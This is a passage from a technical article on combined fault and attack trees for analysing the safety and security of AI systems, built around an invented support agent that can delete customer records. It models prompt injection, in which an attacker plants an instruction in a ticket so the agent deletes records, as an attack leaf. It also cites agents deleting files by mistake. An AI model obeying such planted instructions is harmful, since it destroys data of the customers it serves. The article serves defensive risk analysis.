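# Joint safety and security analysis of AI systems with combined attack trees and fault trees

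## Fault trees, attack trees and the reasons for combining them

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a harmful event down into the accidental failures that can cause it. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that achieve it. Safety engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s and security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s, mostly with little contact between the two groups. A combined tree is any tree that contains both accidental failures and attack steps, so that an analyst can study accidental and deliberate causes of the same harmful event, such as a chemical spill or the loss of a database.

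Combined attack and fault trees suit software agents built on language models, because an accident and an attack can cause the same loss. An agent that can delete files may delete the wrong one because it misread a request, or because somebody planted an instruction where the agent would read it.

### Fault trees

An analyst builds a fault tree backwards, from the harm to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) calls the method deductive for this reason. The harmful outcome at the root is called the top event. A gate below it specifies how lower events cause it. Under an OR gate, the higher event occurs if at least one of the lower events occurs; under an AND gate, it occurs only if all of them do. The analyst keeps splitting events this way until further splitting would serve no purpose. The events at the bottom are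 called leaves, and each can be a broken part, a human error or a software error. Every event in the tree either happens or does not.

Fault tree analysis came out of the American nuclear missile programme. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it in a launch control safety study dated 15 September 1962, according to Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (about 1963), a document for contractors on the Minuteman missile. Ericson (1999), in slides on the history of the technique, dates its development to about 1961 and credits H. Watson of Bell and A. Mearns.

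The plan's worked example has an inadvertent launch as its top event, meaning at least the removal of the silo cover and the ignition of the first stage. Three branches lead to it through an OR gate. In the first, a fault in the flow of commands starts the launch sequence improperly. In the second, random failures produce the launch events without any sequence having started. In the third, the system enters the sequence partway through, after random failures have completed the steps it skipped. The third branch uses an AND gate because neither condition would launch the missile alone. One of Boeing's ground rules was that failures occur at random, so the calculation did not account for someone launching the missile deliberately.

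Other industries were slower to adopt the method. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early risk calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low probability of success that NASA largely abandoned quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear power industry turned to the method after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which became the standard manual.

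Much of what a finished tree has to offer lies in its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of leaves that together cause the top event: take any one leaf away and the rest no longer suffice. Stamatelatos and colleagues use a small tree in which D fails if A fails and either B or C fails. With a dot for AND and a plus for OR,

D = A·(B + C) = A·B + A·C,

so the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. The set {A, B, C} would also bring D down, but it contains a leaf that it does not need. In a larger tree the analyst multiplies out in the same way and then strikes every set that contains a smaller one.

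Cut sets are informative even without numerical values. If a cut set has a single leaf, one human error or broken part can cause the top event on its own, and engineers usually fix these first. If a cut set consists of several identical valves, they provide less protection than they seem to, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all.

A fault tree covers one top event, and only those causes that the analyst judged realistic. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that it therefore does not model every way a system can fail.

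### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a short article for programmers, gives the best-known description of attack trees, the security counterpart of fault trees. The root is the attacker's goal, OR nodes represent alternatives, and AND nodes represent steps that are all required. Schneier had filed a patent application on the idea in December 1996.

His example is a safe. An attacker can open it by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or arranging for a faulty installation beforehand. The attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, for example by eavesdropping. Eavesdropping requires both listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it.

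The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upwards. If the leaves are marked "possible" or "impossible", only two attacks on Schneier's safe are possible, cutting it open and bribing the person who knows the combination. If the values are costs in dollars, the cost of an AND node is the sum of its children's costs, and the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest child. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. If the safe's owner pays the person who knows the combination more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, because threats are now cheaper than bribery. The countermeasure therefore adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe without special equipment.

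Attack trees and fault trees look alike, but only attack trees require the analyst to consider motive. Schneier insists that an attack tree is of little use without knowledge of the attacker: organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students generally will not resort to bribery or blackmail. A fault tree needs no such knowledge, because a component such as a valve has no motives. This difference also affects the calculations, and an OR gate is computed differently in each kind of tree.

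Neither fault trees nor attack trees are strictly trees, because a node can have several parents. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of fourteen ways to model safety and security together, therefore classes both as directed acyclic graphs, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Schneier gives each attack goal its own tree but allows separate trees to share nodes and subtrees.

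An event shared between branches of a fault tree can change the cut sets. Suppose either of two pumps can do the job alone, and each fails if its own motor breaks (M₁ or M₂) or if the common power supply fails (P). Both pumps are out when (M₁ + P)·(M₂ + P), which simplifies to P + M₁·M₂, so power failure is a cut set by itself. An analyst who drew the power failure as two unrelated leaves would wrongly conclude that both pumps could lose power only if two separate failures coincided.

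### The locked door

The classic small example in this field is a door. If somebody has locked it, people inside cannot get out in a fire. If nobody has, a burglar can walk in. One way of drawing it is:

- Harm to the household (OR)
  - People are trapped in a fire (AND)
    - A fire breaks out
    - The door is locked
  - A burglar walks in (AND)
    - A burglar tries the door
    - The door is unlocked

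The gates give two minimal cut sets, {fire, door locked} and {burglar tries the door, door unlocked}. If the analyst adds a leaf directly under the top OR gate for a burglar who forces the door, that leaf alone forms a third.

A safety engineer who has only the diagram's fire branch will recommend leaving the door unlocked, which removes that branch's only cut set. A security engineer who has only the burglar branch will recommend locking the door, which does the same for that branch. Each recommendation is correct for its own branch but creates a condition that the harm in the other branch requires. Kolb and colleagues call this relation antagonism, one of four interactions between safety and security that they describe.

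The set {fire, burglar tries the door} is also a cut set, because if both events happen at the same time, harm follows whether the door is locked or unlocked. An ordinary tree of AND and OR gates misses this cut set because it treats "locked" and "unlocked" as unrelated leaves, with no rule that one excludes the other.

### What safety and security mean for an AI system

The terms "safety" and "security" are easy to tell apart for a door but harder for AI systems, where writers have distinguished them in at least two ways.

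*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what needs protecting. It describes safety as preventing harm that a system might cause to the world around it, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

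Writers also often use "safety" and "security" more broadly. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts the prevention of malicious use as part of safety. Qi and colleagues cite researchers who place many security problems under safety and others who make safety a part of security. By contrast, a US National Science Foundation funding programme for safe AI expressly excluded work on defending against adversaries. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"), recalls that the British government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Chinese technical writing has long used one word, *anquan*, for both ideas, and Zhao complains that engineers who lack separate words find it harder to keep separate records.

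The two ways of separating safety from security give different results for exactly the cases that combined trees are meant to handle. If an attacker tricks an AI agent into deleting a customer's records, the incident is entirely a security matter when classified by intent. When classified by what needs protecting, it starts as a security failure and ends as a harm that safety is supposed to prevent, which is how Qi and colleagues describe such chains.

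Intent is a better rule for sorting the leaves of a tree than where the harm lands, because all the leaves lead to the same top event. Intent also determines how an analyst should estimate a leaf and who should work on it. From here on, safety means freedom from harm caused by accidental failure, and security means protection against harm that someone causes deliberately.

Some cases are hard to classify under this rule. Qi and colleagues place people who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun in a grey area, so an analyst has to decide how to classify them and record the decision. An AI system that pursues the wrong objective with no outsider involved is also an awkward case. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem, and the definition above likewise makes the leaf an accidental failure, because no person intended the harm.

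### An AI agent that can delete customer records

The example throughout is an invented system, and any figures given for it are illustrative. A company uses an AI agent on its customer support desk. The agent reads the tickets that customers write. It also has a credential for the customer database, in effect a username and password, that lets it delete records. The company keeps backups of the database.

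The top event is the permanent loss of customer records, so a deletion that the company can reverse from a backup does not count. The event occurs only if somebody or something removes the records and the company then cannot restore them.

The removal can be an accident, as when a customer asks the company to close one of two accounts and the agent misreads the ticket and deletes the other. It can also be an attack, in which somebody writes a ticket that instructs the agent to delete unrelated records. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an AI system reads so that the system obeys the attacker. In both cases the agent uses the same credential and sends the database the same kind of command.

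The tree does not cover theft or publication of the records, however bad either would be for the company, because neither counts as a loss under this top event. A leak would need its own tree.

### One tree or two

The simplest argument for a single tree is that accidents and attacks can cause the same harm. Customers are no better off if their records were lost by accident rather than deleted by an attacker, and a manager deciding how much to spend on backups needs to know every way the company might come to need them. Experience with medical devices suggests that a safety process on its own can miss security risks. Manufacturers in the United States already worked under risk management rules, but Qi and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress legislated on the matter in 2022.

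A stronger reason to combine the trees is that accidents and attacks can occur together in ways that separate analyses miss. Suppose a safety team draws a fault tree for the support agent and finds a pair of events in which the agent deletes records by mistake and the backup job has been failing unnoticed. A security team draws an attack tree and finds another pair, in which an attacker makes the agent delete records and also destroys the backups. Neither tree shows that an attacker could cause the deletion when the backups happen to have failed already, or that the agent could delete records by mistake after an attacker has destroyed the backups. Each of these two pairs is a mixed cut set, a minimal cut set with at least one accidental failure and at least one attack step. Omitting them matters in practice because an attacker has less to do when the backups have already failed.

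In a similar example from Zhao, a self-driving car manufacturer argues that its vehicle has a safeguard for every hazard the analysts identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes the perception system's thresholds. This invalidates the safety argument, although reviewers who looked only at hazards would have found nothing wrong with it. Attackers can also exploit safety features. Kolb and colleagues mention intruders who trigger a fire alarm so that the fire-safety lock releases.

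Safety and security measures also interact, as in the door example. Passwords protect patients' data but hinder staff during an emergency. Remote sensors help operators monitor the safety of a power plant but give hackers more ways in. Lin and colleagues observe that in AI systems, openness about how a model works helps developers debug it but may reveal its weaknesses to an attacker, and that heavy training against hostile inputs can make a model less accurate on ordinary ones.

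Safety and security differ in ways that support analysing them separately, and Qi and colleagues describe most of these differences. Security work needs people practised at thinking like an adversary, while safety work often needs people who understand how a system's errors affect the society around it. The evidence differs even more than the expertise. Accidental failures are fairly stable once identified, so past data give usable probabilities. But an attacker who controls the route to a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if it would occur by accident only once in a million times. Security analysts therefore prefer to reason from the worst case. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so the attack side of a tree goes out of date sooner.

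Covering safety and security under one heading also risks neglecting one of them. Qi and colleagues found that a 2023 language-model report by Touvron and colleagues used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of the model. A company also cannot share a combined tree as freely as a fault tree, because the combined tree lists workable attacks. Similarly, the United States has often found nuclear security techniques harder to share with other countries than nuclear safety techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

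These objections apply more to merging the teams than to merging the trees. Under Boeing's plan of the 1960s, each contractor prepared the detailed fault trees for its own equipment, and one integrating contractor checked that they were compatible and assembled them into a whole. Safety and security specialists could divide their work the same way. Zhao cites a similar framework by Johnson and Kelly, in which the two groups keep their own activities and exchange information at agreed points.

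After the merger, each leaf must still be labelled as a failure or an attack. Kolb and colleagues found that existing methods mostly merge earlier safety and security models without adding constructs to represent how safety and security interact. They also found that analysts can't study trade-offs between failures and attacks with a method that treats both as the same kind of event.

Not every system needs a combined tree. If the accidents and attacks share no event, condition or safeguard, combining the trees produces two separate trees under an OR gate, and a company loses very little by keeping them apart. A combined tree is more useful for the support agent because the credential and the backups matter to both the accident and the attack.

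## Choosing a form of combined tree

Published combined trees differ mainly in where an analyst can place attacks and whether the tree can represent time. The more elaborate forms take longer to draw and need more computing, so it helps to identify first which relations between safety and security the system has. Kolb and colleagues use four such relations, taken from earlier work by Kriaa and colleagues.

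Safety and security can be related in four ways. In antagonism, a measure for one side harms the other, as when a locked door keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. In conditional dependency, one side holds only if the other does. *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, by Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues, gives the example of a lock, which keeps burglars out only if it works properly. In a tree, this dependency appears as a path from an event on one side to an event on the other. In mutual reinforcement, a measure for one side also helps the other. For example, a fire door slows a fire and is harder to break down. In the fourth relation, independence, the two sides do not interact.

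### Attack trees under the leaves of a fault tree

The simplest form starts from a finished fault tree. Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian developed it for the control systems of critical infrastructure in *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees* (2009). For each leaf, the analyst asks whether an attacker could cause that failure and, if so, draws an attack tree beneath it with the failure as its goal. For the support agent, the leaf "the backups are unusable" might get an attack tree in which an AND gate joins two steps, breaking into the backup account and deleting the stored copies. The backups can also fail by accident, so an OR gate joins the accident to the attack.

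If every failure and every attack step has a probability, the analyst can compute the probability of the top event. Nai Fovino and colleagues did this for a toxic spill at a chemical plant, using a tree with eight gates.

This form already finds mixed cut sets. Write f₁ for an accidental deletion by the agent, f₂ for a backup job that has been failing unnoticed, a₁ for a deletion that an attacker induces and a₂ for an attack on the backups. Permanent loss is then

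(f₁ + a₁)·(f₂ + a₂) = f₁·f₂ + f₁·a₂ + a₁·f₂ + a₁·a₂,

and the two middle terms are the mixed ones.

In this form, an attack can cause a failure, but an accidental failure can't contribute to an attack, because the attack trees sit below the fault tree and influence runs only upwards. Suppose the company runs a filter that removes suspicious text from tickets, and the filter sometimes crashes. A planted instruction reaches the agent only while the filter is down, so the crash belongs under an AND gate in the attack tree, but this form doesn't allow accidental failures there.

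An analyst can work around this by moving the AND gate up into the fault tree, with "hostile text arrives" and "the filter is down" as leaves beneath it. This gives the correct cut sets. But the fault tree then contains a leaf that only an attacker can cause, which a safety engineer listing accidents would not have included, and a long attack has to be split in two wherever an accident contributes to it.

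Kolb and colleagues also point out that the form assumes the attacker's ultimate goal is the fault tree's top event, whereas real attackers often force a failure as a step towards something else. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. This problem matters less for the support agent, because the company wants to prevent the loss of records whatever the attacker's ultimate goal.

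### Attacks and failures side by side

A component fault tree divides a large fault tree into one small tree per component, with ports through which failures pass between components. In 2013 Steiner and Liggesmeyer proposed adding security to such trees, because engineers were leaving attacks out of safety analyses even as more systems became reachable from outside. Attacks become separate leaves that can appear anywhere in the tree, so an AND gate can combine the filter crash with the hostile ticket. Attacks can influence failures and vice versa.

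In *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, Fockel, Schubert and colleagues used this form for a car that drives itself on motorways. The car calculates its position once from satellite signals and once by matching sensor data to a map, then checks whether the two positions agree. The tree represents this check as an AND gate, because the check would catch a single wrong position. An attacker who tampers with the satellite data therefore also needs the sensor-based position to be wrong, which can happen by accident. The gate is slightly pessimistic because it includes cases in which both positions are wrong but disagree, which the check would catch.

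Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, applied component fault trees with added attack events to an off-road robot, an adaptive cruise control, a smart farming scenario and an infusion pump. In all four, he found causes of failure that an ordinary component fault tree would not have contained, which is almost guaranteed when attack events are added. His more useful finding is that some failure scenarios needed an attack but no component failure, so reliable components do not protect against them.

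Researchers disagree about how to compute with these trees. Kolb and colleagues write that the trees allow the same analyses as ordinary fault trees, so existing tools still work. This is true for finding cut sets, but in a later paper Steiner and Liggesmeyer deny that a tree with both kinds of leaf can be analysed like a normal one. They give failures a probability between 0 and 1 and attacks a coarser rating such as low, medium or high, because they think simpler scales make more sense for attacks. A mixed cut set then has two ratings. For example, if it combines the agent deleting records by mistake, with probability 0.01, and an attack on the backups rated "low", the cut set is rated (0.01, low). An analyst can rank it below (0.05, high), but has no rule for comparing it with (0.001, high).

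Steiner and Liggesmeyer also remark that an attack is very unlikely to cause harm if it appears only in cut sets with several improbable, independent failures. This is sound if the attacker strikes at random, but much weaker if the attacker can wait for those failures and see when they have happened.

Component fault trees cannot represent the order of events. They can express antagonism only if the analyst adds a NOT gate, which is true when its input is false. In the door example, "the door is locked" would feed the fire branch directly and the burglar branch through a NOT gate. The two conditions then exclude each other, and a tool that handles NOT gates can find the cut set {fire, burglar tries the door}, which it would miss if the tree had only AND and OR gates.

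### Gates that depend on time

AND and OR gates are static: their output depends only on which events have happened. Dynamic gates also take account of when. Kumar and Stoelinga merged attack trees and fault trees that both have dynamic gates, in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017), and called the result an attack-fault tree. Four dynamic gates do most of the work:

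- **Sequential AND.** The attacker must finish each step before starting the next. If breaking into the backup account takes two days and deleting the copies takes one, the attack takes three days. Under an ordinary AND gate the attacker could do both at once and finish in two.
- **Priority AND.** The events must happen in a given order, though neither has to wait for the other to start. If the alarm on the backup job breaks before the job itself does, nobody hears about the fault. If the job breaks first, the alarm goes off.
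- **Spare.** A standby takes over when the main component fails, and the gate fails only when no standby is left. A second backup site would be one.
- **Functional dependency.** One trigger makes several other events happen at once. If the same cloud account holds the database and the backups, losing the account takes out both.

Ignoring the order of failures can noticeably distort a result. If the alarm and the backup job fail independently at the same constant rate, the alarm fails first in half of the cases where both fail. A static AND gate also counts the cases where the backup job fails first, so its result is twice the correct figure.

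Attack-fault trees also have attacker profiles, which set values such as resources and skill for the attack steps, so an analyst can use the same tree to examine attacks by a bored customer and by an organised gang. In his doctoral thesis, *Truth or dare* (2018), Kumar adds that the usual bottom-up calculation on attack trees works for one attribute at a time and requires that no node has two parents, which he considers unrealistic.

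To get numbers from the tree, the analyst translates it into a network of stochastic timed automata. Each automaton is a small model with a few states and a clock, and it moves between states at random times. A program called UPPAAL then simulates the network many times and estimates the likelihood, time and cost of an attack from the runs. Simulation estimates rare events poorly. If permanent loss has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no loss.

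Attack-fault trees can express all four relations, but antagonism requires a workaround because the trees have no NOT gate. The analyst creates two opposite events and sets the probability of each to zero whenever the other is active. Kolb and colleagues find this somewhat artificial.

### The oil pipeline

The main demonstration of attack-fault trees concerns an oil pipeline, and the other example is the locked door. Kumar and Stoelinga look for qualitative measures that trace a system failure to its root causes and quantitative measures that give the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption. Kolb and colleagues call the pipeline study medium-sized but realistic, and the largest attack-fault tree they count has 24 gates.

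Pipelines have since become the closest thing this field has to a common test case. Kolb and colleagues also list a pipeline model of 19 gates that uses Boolean-logic-driven Markov processes, and another that uses Bayesian networks. *AFMT*, a framework that adds maintenance to safety and security, uses an oil pipeline too. Reusing pipelines makes the methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show how well any of them would work for an AI system that fails mostly by misreading text.

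The pipeline also served as a test for the sharpest critique of the original method. In *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024) objects that the automata become unmanageably large for larger trees. He also objects that earlier papers describe the gates' behaviour only informally and define the measures only through the automata, which makes it hard to tell whether a computed figure is the one the analyst wanted. For example, an earlier automaton model of attack trees was supposed to give the minimum attack time but arguably gave only a lower bound on it.

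Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's paper gives a method for computing the full trade-off between an attacker's cost and chance of success in an attack-fault tree. This trade-off is a Pareto front, the set of attacks for which a better chance always costs more. According to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, earlier analyses measured individual attacks in several ways but never computed the whole front. Kolb and colleagues are inconsistent on this point, crediting attack-fault trees with Pareto fronts in one passage and saying in another that none of the forms they surveyed had been used to study trade-offs this way. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's account is more specific and probably right. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019), an earlier follow-up to Kumar and Stoelinga's work, instead treats times and costs as parameters and solves for the values at which an attack can succeed.

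### Countermeasures in the tree

None of the forms described so far has a special symbol for a countermeasure. Sabaliauskaite and Mathur introduced one in 2015 with the failure-attack-countermeasure graph. The analyst imports the fault trees from the safety assessment, adds the safety countermeasures, attaches attack trees to the failures, and then adds the security countermeasures. An OR gate above each attacked failure shows that the failure can also happen without an attacker. The published example has nine gates and models a vessel that can burst from overpressure.

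The order of work suits a company that already has a safety analysis, and the finished graph shows which failures and attacks have no countermeasure. But attacks again appear only beneath failures, so the graph can show how security affects safety but not the reverse.

The form is also less developed for calculation than it may look. Kolb and colleagues say that it supports the same analyses as fault trees refined by attack trees, and that its triggers could allow analysis of behaviour over time. However, *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) notes that the original paper contains no semantic or qualitative analysis of the graph. Anyone who wants numerical results would first have to define the rules for calculating them. Attack-fault-defense trees are a more recent way of including countermeasures. *Safety and Security Dependencies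 for Gridshield* (Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a mechanism that protects power grids.

### Components that break and recover

In all the trees above, a leaf either happens or does not. Many components fail, get repaired and fail again, and Boolean-logic-driven Markov processes can model this. The analyst keeps the tree but replaces each leaf with a small model of the states a component can be in and the rates at which it moves between them.

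A backup job would have two states, working and failed. It fails at a rate λ and staff repair it at a rate μ, so in the long run it is down for a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the time. If it runs for 100 days on average before failing and repairs take five days, it is down 5/105 of the time, or just under 5 per cent.

An attack step is idle, active or successful. It stays idle until a trigger, drawn as an arrow from another event, activates it. The time from activation to success follows an exponential distribution. If success takes ten days on average, the chance that the attacker succeeds within five is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. The exponential distribution implies that an attacker who has been trying for a month is no closer to success than one who started today. This assumption suits blind guessing but not an attacker who learns from each failed ticket.

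According to Kolb and colleagues, analysts can compute the mean time to a successful attack, the probability of success within a given time, and a list of event sequences ranked by probability. Each sequence is roughly a cut set that also records the order of events. The form can express all four relations, and it handles antagonism more naturally than attack-fault trees do. For example, two leaves can share a small model of a door, with one leaf active when the door is locked and the other when it is unlocked.

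State/event fault trees also give components states, and can model, for example, a fire that traps people only while the door is locked. But their attack steps cannot depend on accidental failures, so the one-way restriction applies again.

### What happens after the event

A bow-tie extends a fault tree past its top event, with the fault tree on the left, the hazardous event in the middle and a tree of consequences on the right. On the fault tree side, the analyst draws a barrier against a failure as an AND gate, so that the failure spreads only if the barrier also fails. Attack tree bow-ties, which Kolb and colleagues date to 2018 in their survey, add attack trees under the leaves of the fault tree.

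In a bow-tie, analysts give every leaf a likelihood level, and each cut set then gets one level for safety and one for security. Bow-ties are therefore one of the few forms that show trade-offs between safety and security. The published example, a chemical facility, has 12 controls.

For the support agent, one could put "records deleted" in the middle and use the right-hand side to separate a deletion the company reverses within an hour from one it cannot reverse. But the attack trees attach only to the left-hand side, so they cannot cover an attacker who destroys the backups, which happens on the right. A company that cares about permanent loss does better to make permanent loss the top event and put the backups below it, as the example does.

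Bow-ties are also subject to the one-way restriction, since attacks again only refine failures.

### Matching the form to the system

The table compares the six forms. It follows Kolb and colleagues, except that the triggers in failure-attack-countermeasure graphs count as notation only, because the original paper did not analyse them.

| Form | Direction of influence | Time and order | States | Consequences | Software |
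|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree with attack trees under its leaves | Security to safety | No | No | No | None listed |
| Component fault tree with attack events | Both ways | No | No | No | SafeTbox; Steiner's prototype |
| Attack-fault tree | Both ways | Yes | No | No | UPPAAL |
| Failure-attack-countermeasure graph | Security to safety | Triggers, not analysed | No | No | None listed |
| Boolean-logic-driven Markov process | Both ways | Yes | Yes | No | KB3, Figaro |
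| Bow-tie with attack trees | Security to safety | No | No | Yes | None listed |

A sensible rule is to choose the simplest form that can express the dependencies in the system. If attackers can only cause failures that might also happen by accident, it is enough to attach attack trees to the leaves of a fault tree. If an accident can also make an attack possible, the analyst needs a form in which failures and attacks mix freely. Dynamic gates are needed when the order of events matters, and a model that includes repair needs states. A Bayesian network can include two top events in one model, such as loss and theft of the records, but its logic is in probability tables, which are harder to read than gates.

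The support agent's tree must let failures influence attacks as well as the reverse, because a crashed filter can let an attack through. It does not need dynamic gates at first. The simplest form that fits is Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's static tree. He calls it an attack-fault tree, as Kumar and Stoelinga call theirs, but it lacks their dynamic gates. Its only gates are AND and OR, its leaves are failures and attack steps, and its root has the value 1 if the top event happens and 0 otherwise.

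A first version for the support agent, with the filter included, would be:

- Permanent loss of customer records (AND)
  - The records are gone from the database (OR)
    - The agent misreads a ticket and deletes them (failure)
    - The agent obeys a planted instruction (AND)
      - An attacker plants an instruction in a ticket (attack)
      - The ticket filter is down (failure)
  - The company cannot restore the records (OR)
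    - The backup job has been failing unnoticed (failure)
    - An attacker destroys the backups (attack)

This is enough to find the cut sets and shared safeguards. It sometimes gets the timing wrong, though usually on the cautious side. Suppose the agent deletes records on Monday, the company restores them on Tuesday and the backups fail on Wednesday. The events in both halves of the tree have happened, so the root is 1, even though no customer has lost anything. Defining the second half as "the company cannot restore the records when it tries to" fixes this. Careful wording like this can often replace a dynamic gate.

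The same combined tree can sometimes represent attackers who know different things. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives an example of a system that shuts down if either of its two components is disabled. A component is disabled only if it fails by accident, with probability 0.5, and the attacker also attacks it, at a cost of 10. An attacker who can't see which components have failed can spend 10 for a success probability of 0.5, or 20 for 0.75. An attacker who can see the failures first can attack one failed component, or do nothing if neither has failed. This also succeeds with probability 0.75, but costs at most 10, and 7.5 on average. The two cases have the same tree and gates, and differ only in which failures the attacker can observe beforehand, so a company whose public status page announces backup outages should record that fact alongside the tree.

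An analyst needs a dynamic tree when the outcome depends on which of several processes finishes first. Suppose the company keeps each backup for 30 days. A deletion that nobody notices for 31 days is then permanent, although no backup ever failed. If the company only wants to know that this can happen, a static leaf such as "nobody notices before the last good copy expires" is enough. If the time to notice is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten days, the analyst can calculate the leaf's probability separately as e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. But a single leaf is not enough if an attacker is meanwhile working through the steps needed to reach the backups, while staff repair the filter and look for missing records. Whether the customers lose their records then depends on which process finishes first, and the analyst needs an attack-fault tree or, if repairs matter, a Boolean-logic-driven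 Markov process.

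## Listing the accidental failures and the attacks

Any form of tree can contain only the events that somebody thought of. The analysts therefore agree on what the system includes, then list the failures and attacks before they draw any gates.

### The boundary and the data flows

For the support agent, the top event is the permanent loss of customer records. The agent, the ticket filter, the database, the backups and the staff who restore records clearly belong inside the system boundary. The supplier of the language model is harder to place. A safety engineer may treat it as an outside service that either answers or doesn't, whereas a security engineer will ask who can change the model. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) points out that in PAS 11281, a specification on how security affects the safety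 of connected vehicles, security concerns can alter the system boundary, among other things. Safety and security engineers should therefore settle the boundary together.

The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram showing the processes, the data stores, the outside people and systems that exchange data with them, and the trust boundaries. A trust boundary lies wherever data or authority passes between parties that the company trusts to different degrees, such as a customer and the agent.

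A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a method from the chemical industry that can be used to list the possible failures and attacks for each data flow in the diagram. A team asks what would happen if the data in each flow were missing, late or wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues did this for a self-driving golf cart and included malicious acts among the possible causes. For a missing camera image, they listed two causes, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens. Either could make the cart stop needlessly, which is dangerous in the middle of a junction. They recommended automatic checks that the camera is sending images and that the images are good enough, which would help in both cases.

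Part of such a list for the support agent might look like this:

| Data flow | Deviation | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to agent | Wrong content | A customer gives somebody else's account number | An attacker plants an instruction |
| Agent to database | Wrong command | The agent misreads the ticket | An attacker uses a stolen copy of the credential |
| Database to agent | No answer | A lookup times out, and the agent treats the account as unused | An attacker floods the database with requests |
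| Database to backups | No copy | The backup job fails unnoticed | An attacker switches the job off |

Bloomfield and colleagues put safety and security experts in one team from the start. They argue that both are needed to judge how likely somebody is to exploit a weakness and how well a safeguard would work. This is a good reason to assess the events together, but a weaker reason to list them together. In a joint meeting, everyone may accept the first plausible explanation for a missing backup. If the two groups first work separately from the same diagram, each has to find its own cause for every deviation. They can then compare their lists row by row and discuss any cell that only one group has filled.

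### Failures in which nothing breaks

Accidental failures are harder to list for an AI system than for a pump, because the AI system can cause harm while working exactly as built. The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and for hazards from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse (ISO 21448), as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a shortfall in performance. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), it leads to hazardous behaviour when particular circumstances, called triggering conditions, activate it.

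The distinction between a weakness and an event helps in wording the leaves. Suppose the support agent is poor at telling apart two accounts of the same customer. This weakness is always present, so it is not an event. The analyst can instead use two leaves under an AND gate: "a ticket mentions more than one account" and "the agent picks the wrong one".

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, use triggering conditions in this way in a fault tree for a car's perception system. One of the system's two sensors can fail on small or hidden objects, and the other can fail in dense traffic or at long distances. Gansch and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks for such systems, partly because a fault tree accepts only yes-or-no events, whereas an object can be largely hidden, partly hidden or in full view. An analyst using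 a fault tree therefore needs conditions with a clear cut-off, such as whether a ticket mentions more than one account, rather than whether it is confusing, which staff may disagree about.

Unfamiliar input is the best-known triggering condition. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart indoors, they put a panel with a picture of a car in front of it. The recognition software often classified the panel as a bed, most likely because of the white space around the car. The problem did not appear in their simulation, so a list based on simulation alone would have missed it. For the support agent, unfamiliar input could be a forwarded email chain containing another customer's account number.

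An agent can also misinterpret a clear instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents fail, gives the example of an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old". The same kind of mistake could happen when a customer asks the company to close "my old account".

Errors from tools are easier to overlook, because the model may interpret the customer's request correctly. Suppose the agent checks for open orders before it deletes an account. The lookup times out and returns nothing, so the agent concludes there are no orders. The timeout is an ordinary fault, but the deletion also depends on the agent mistaking "no answer" for "no orders". The analyst should list both, because the company can fix either one.

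Engineers can't rule out a component just because its breakdown would be harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* argues that car parts with the lowest rating under ISO 26262, called QM, can still contribute to a hazard under ISO 21448. If the company used a second model to summarise tickets, a crash would only delay the agent's work, but a wrong summary could lead the agent to delete the wrong account.

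### From a misclassification to a fault tree

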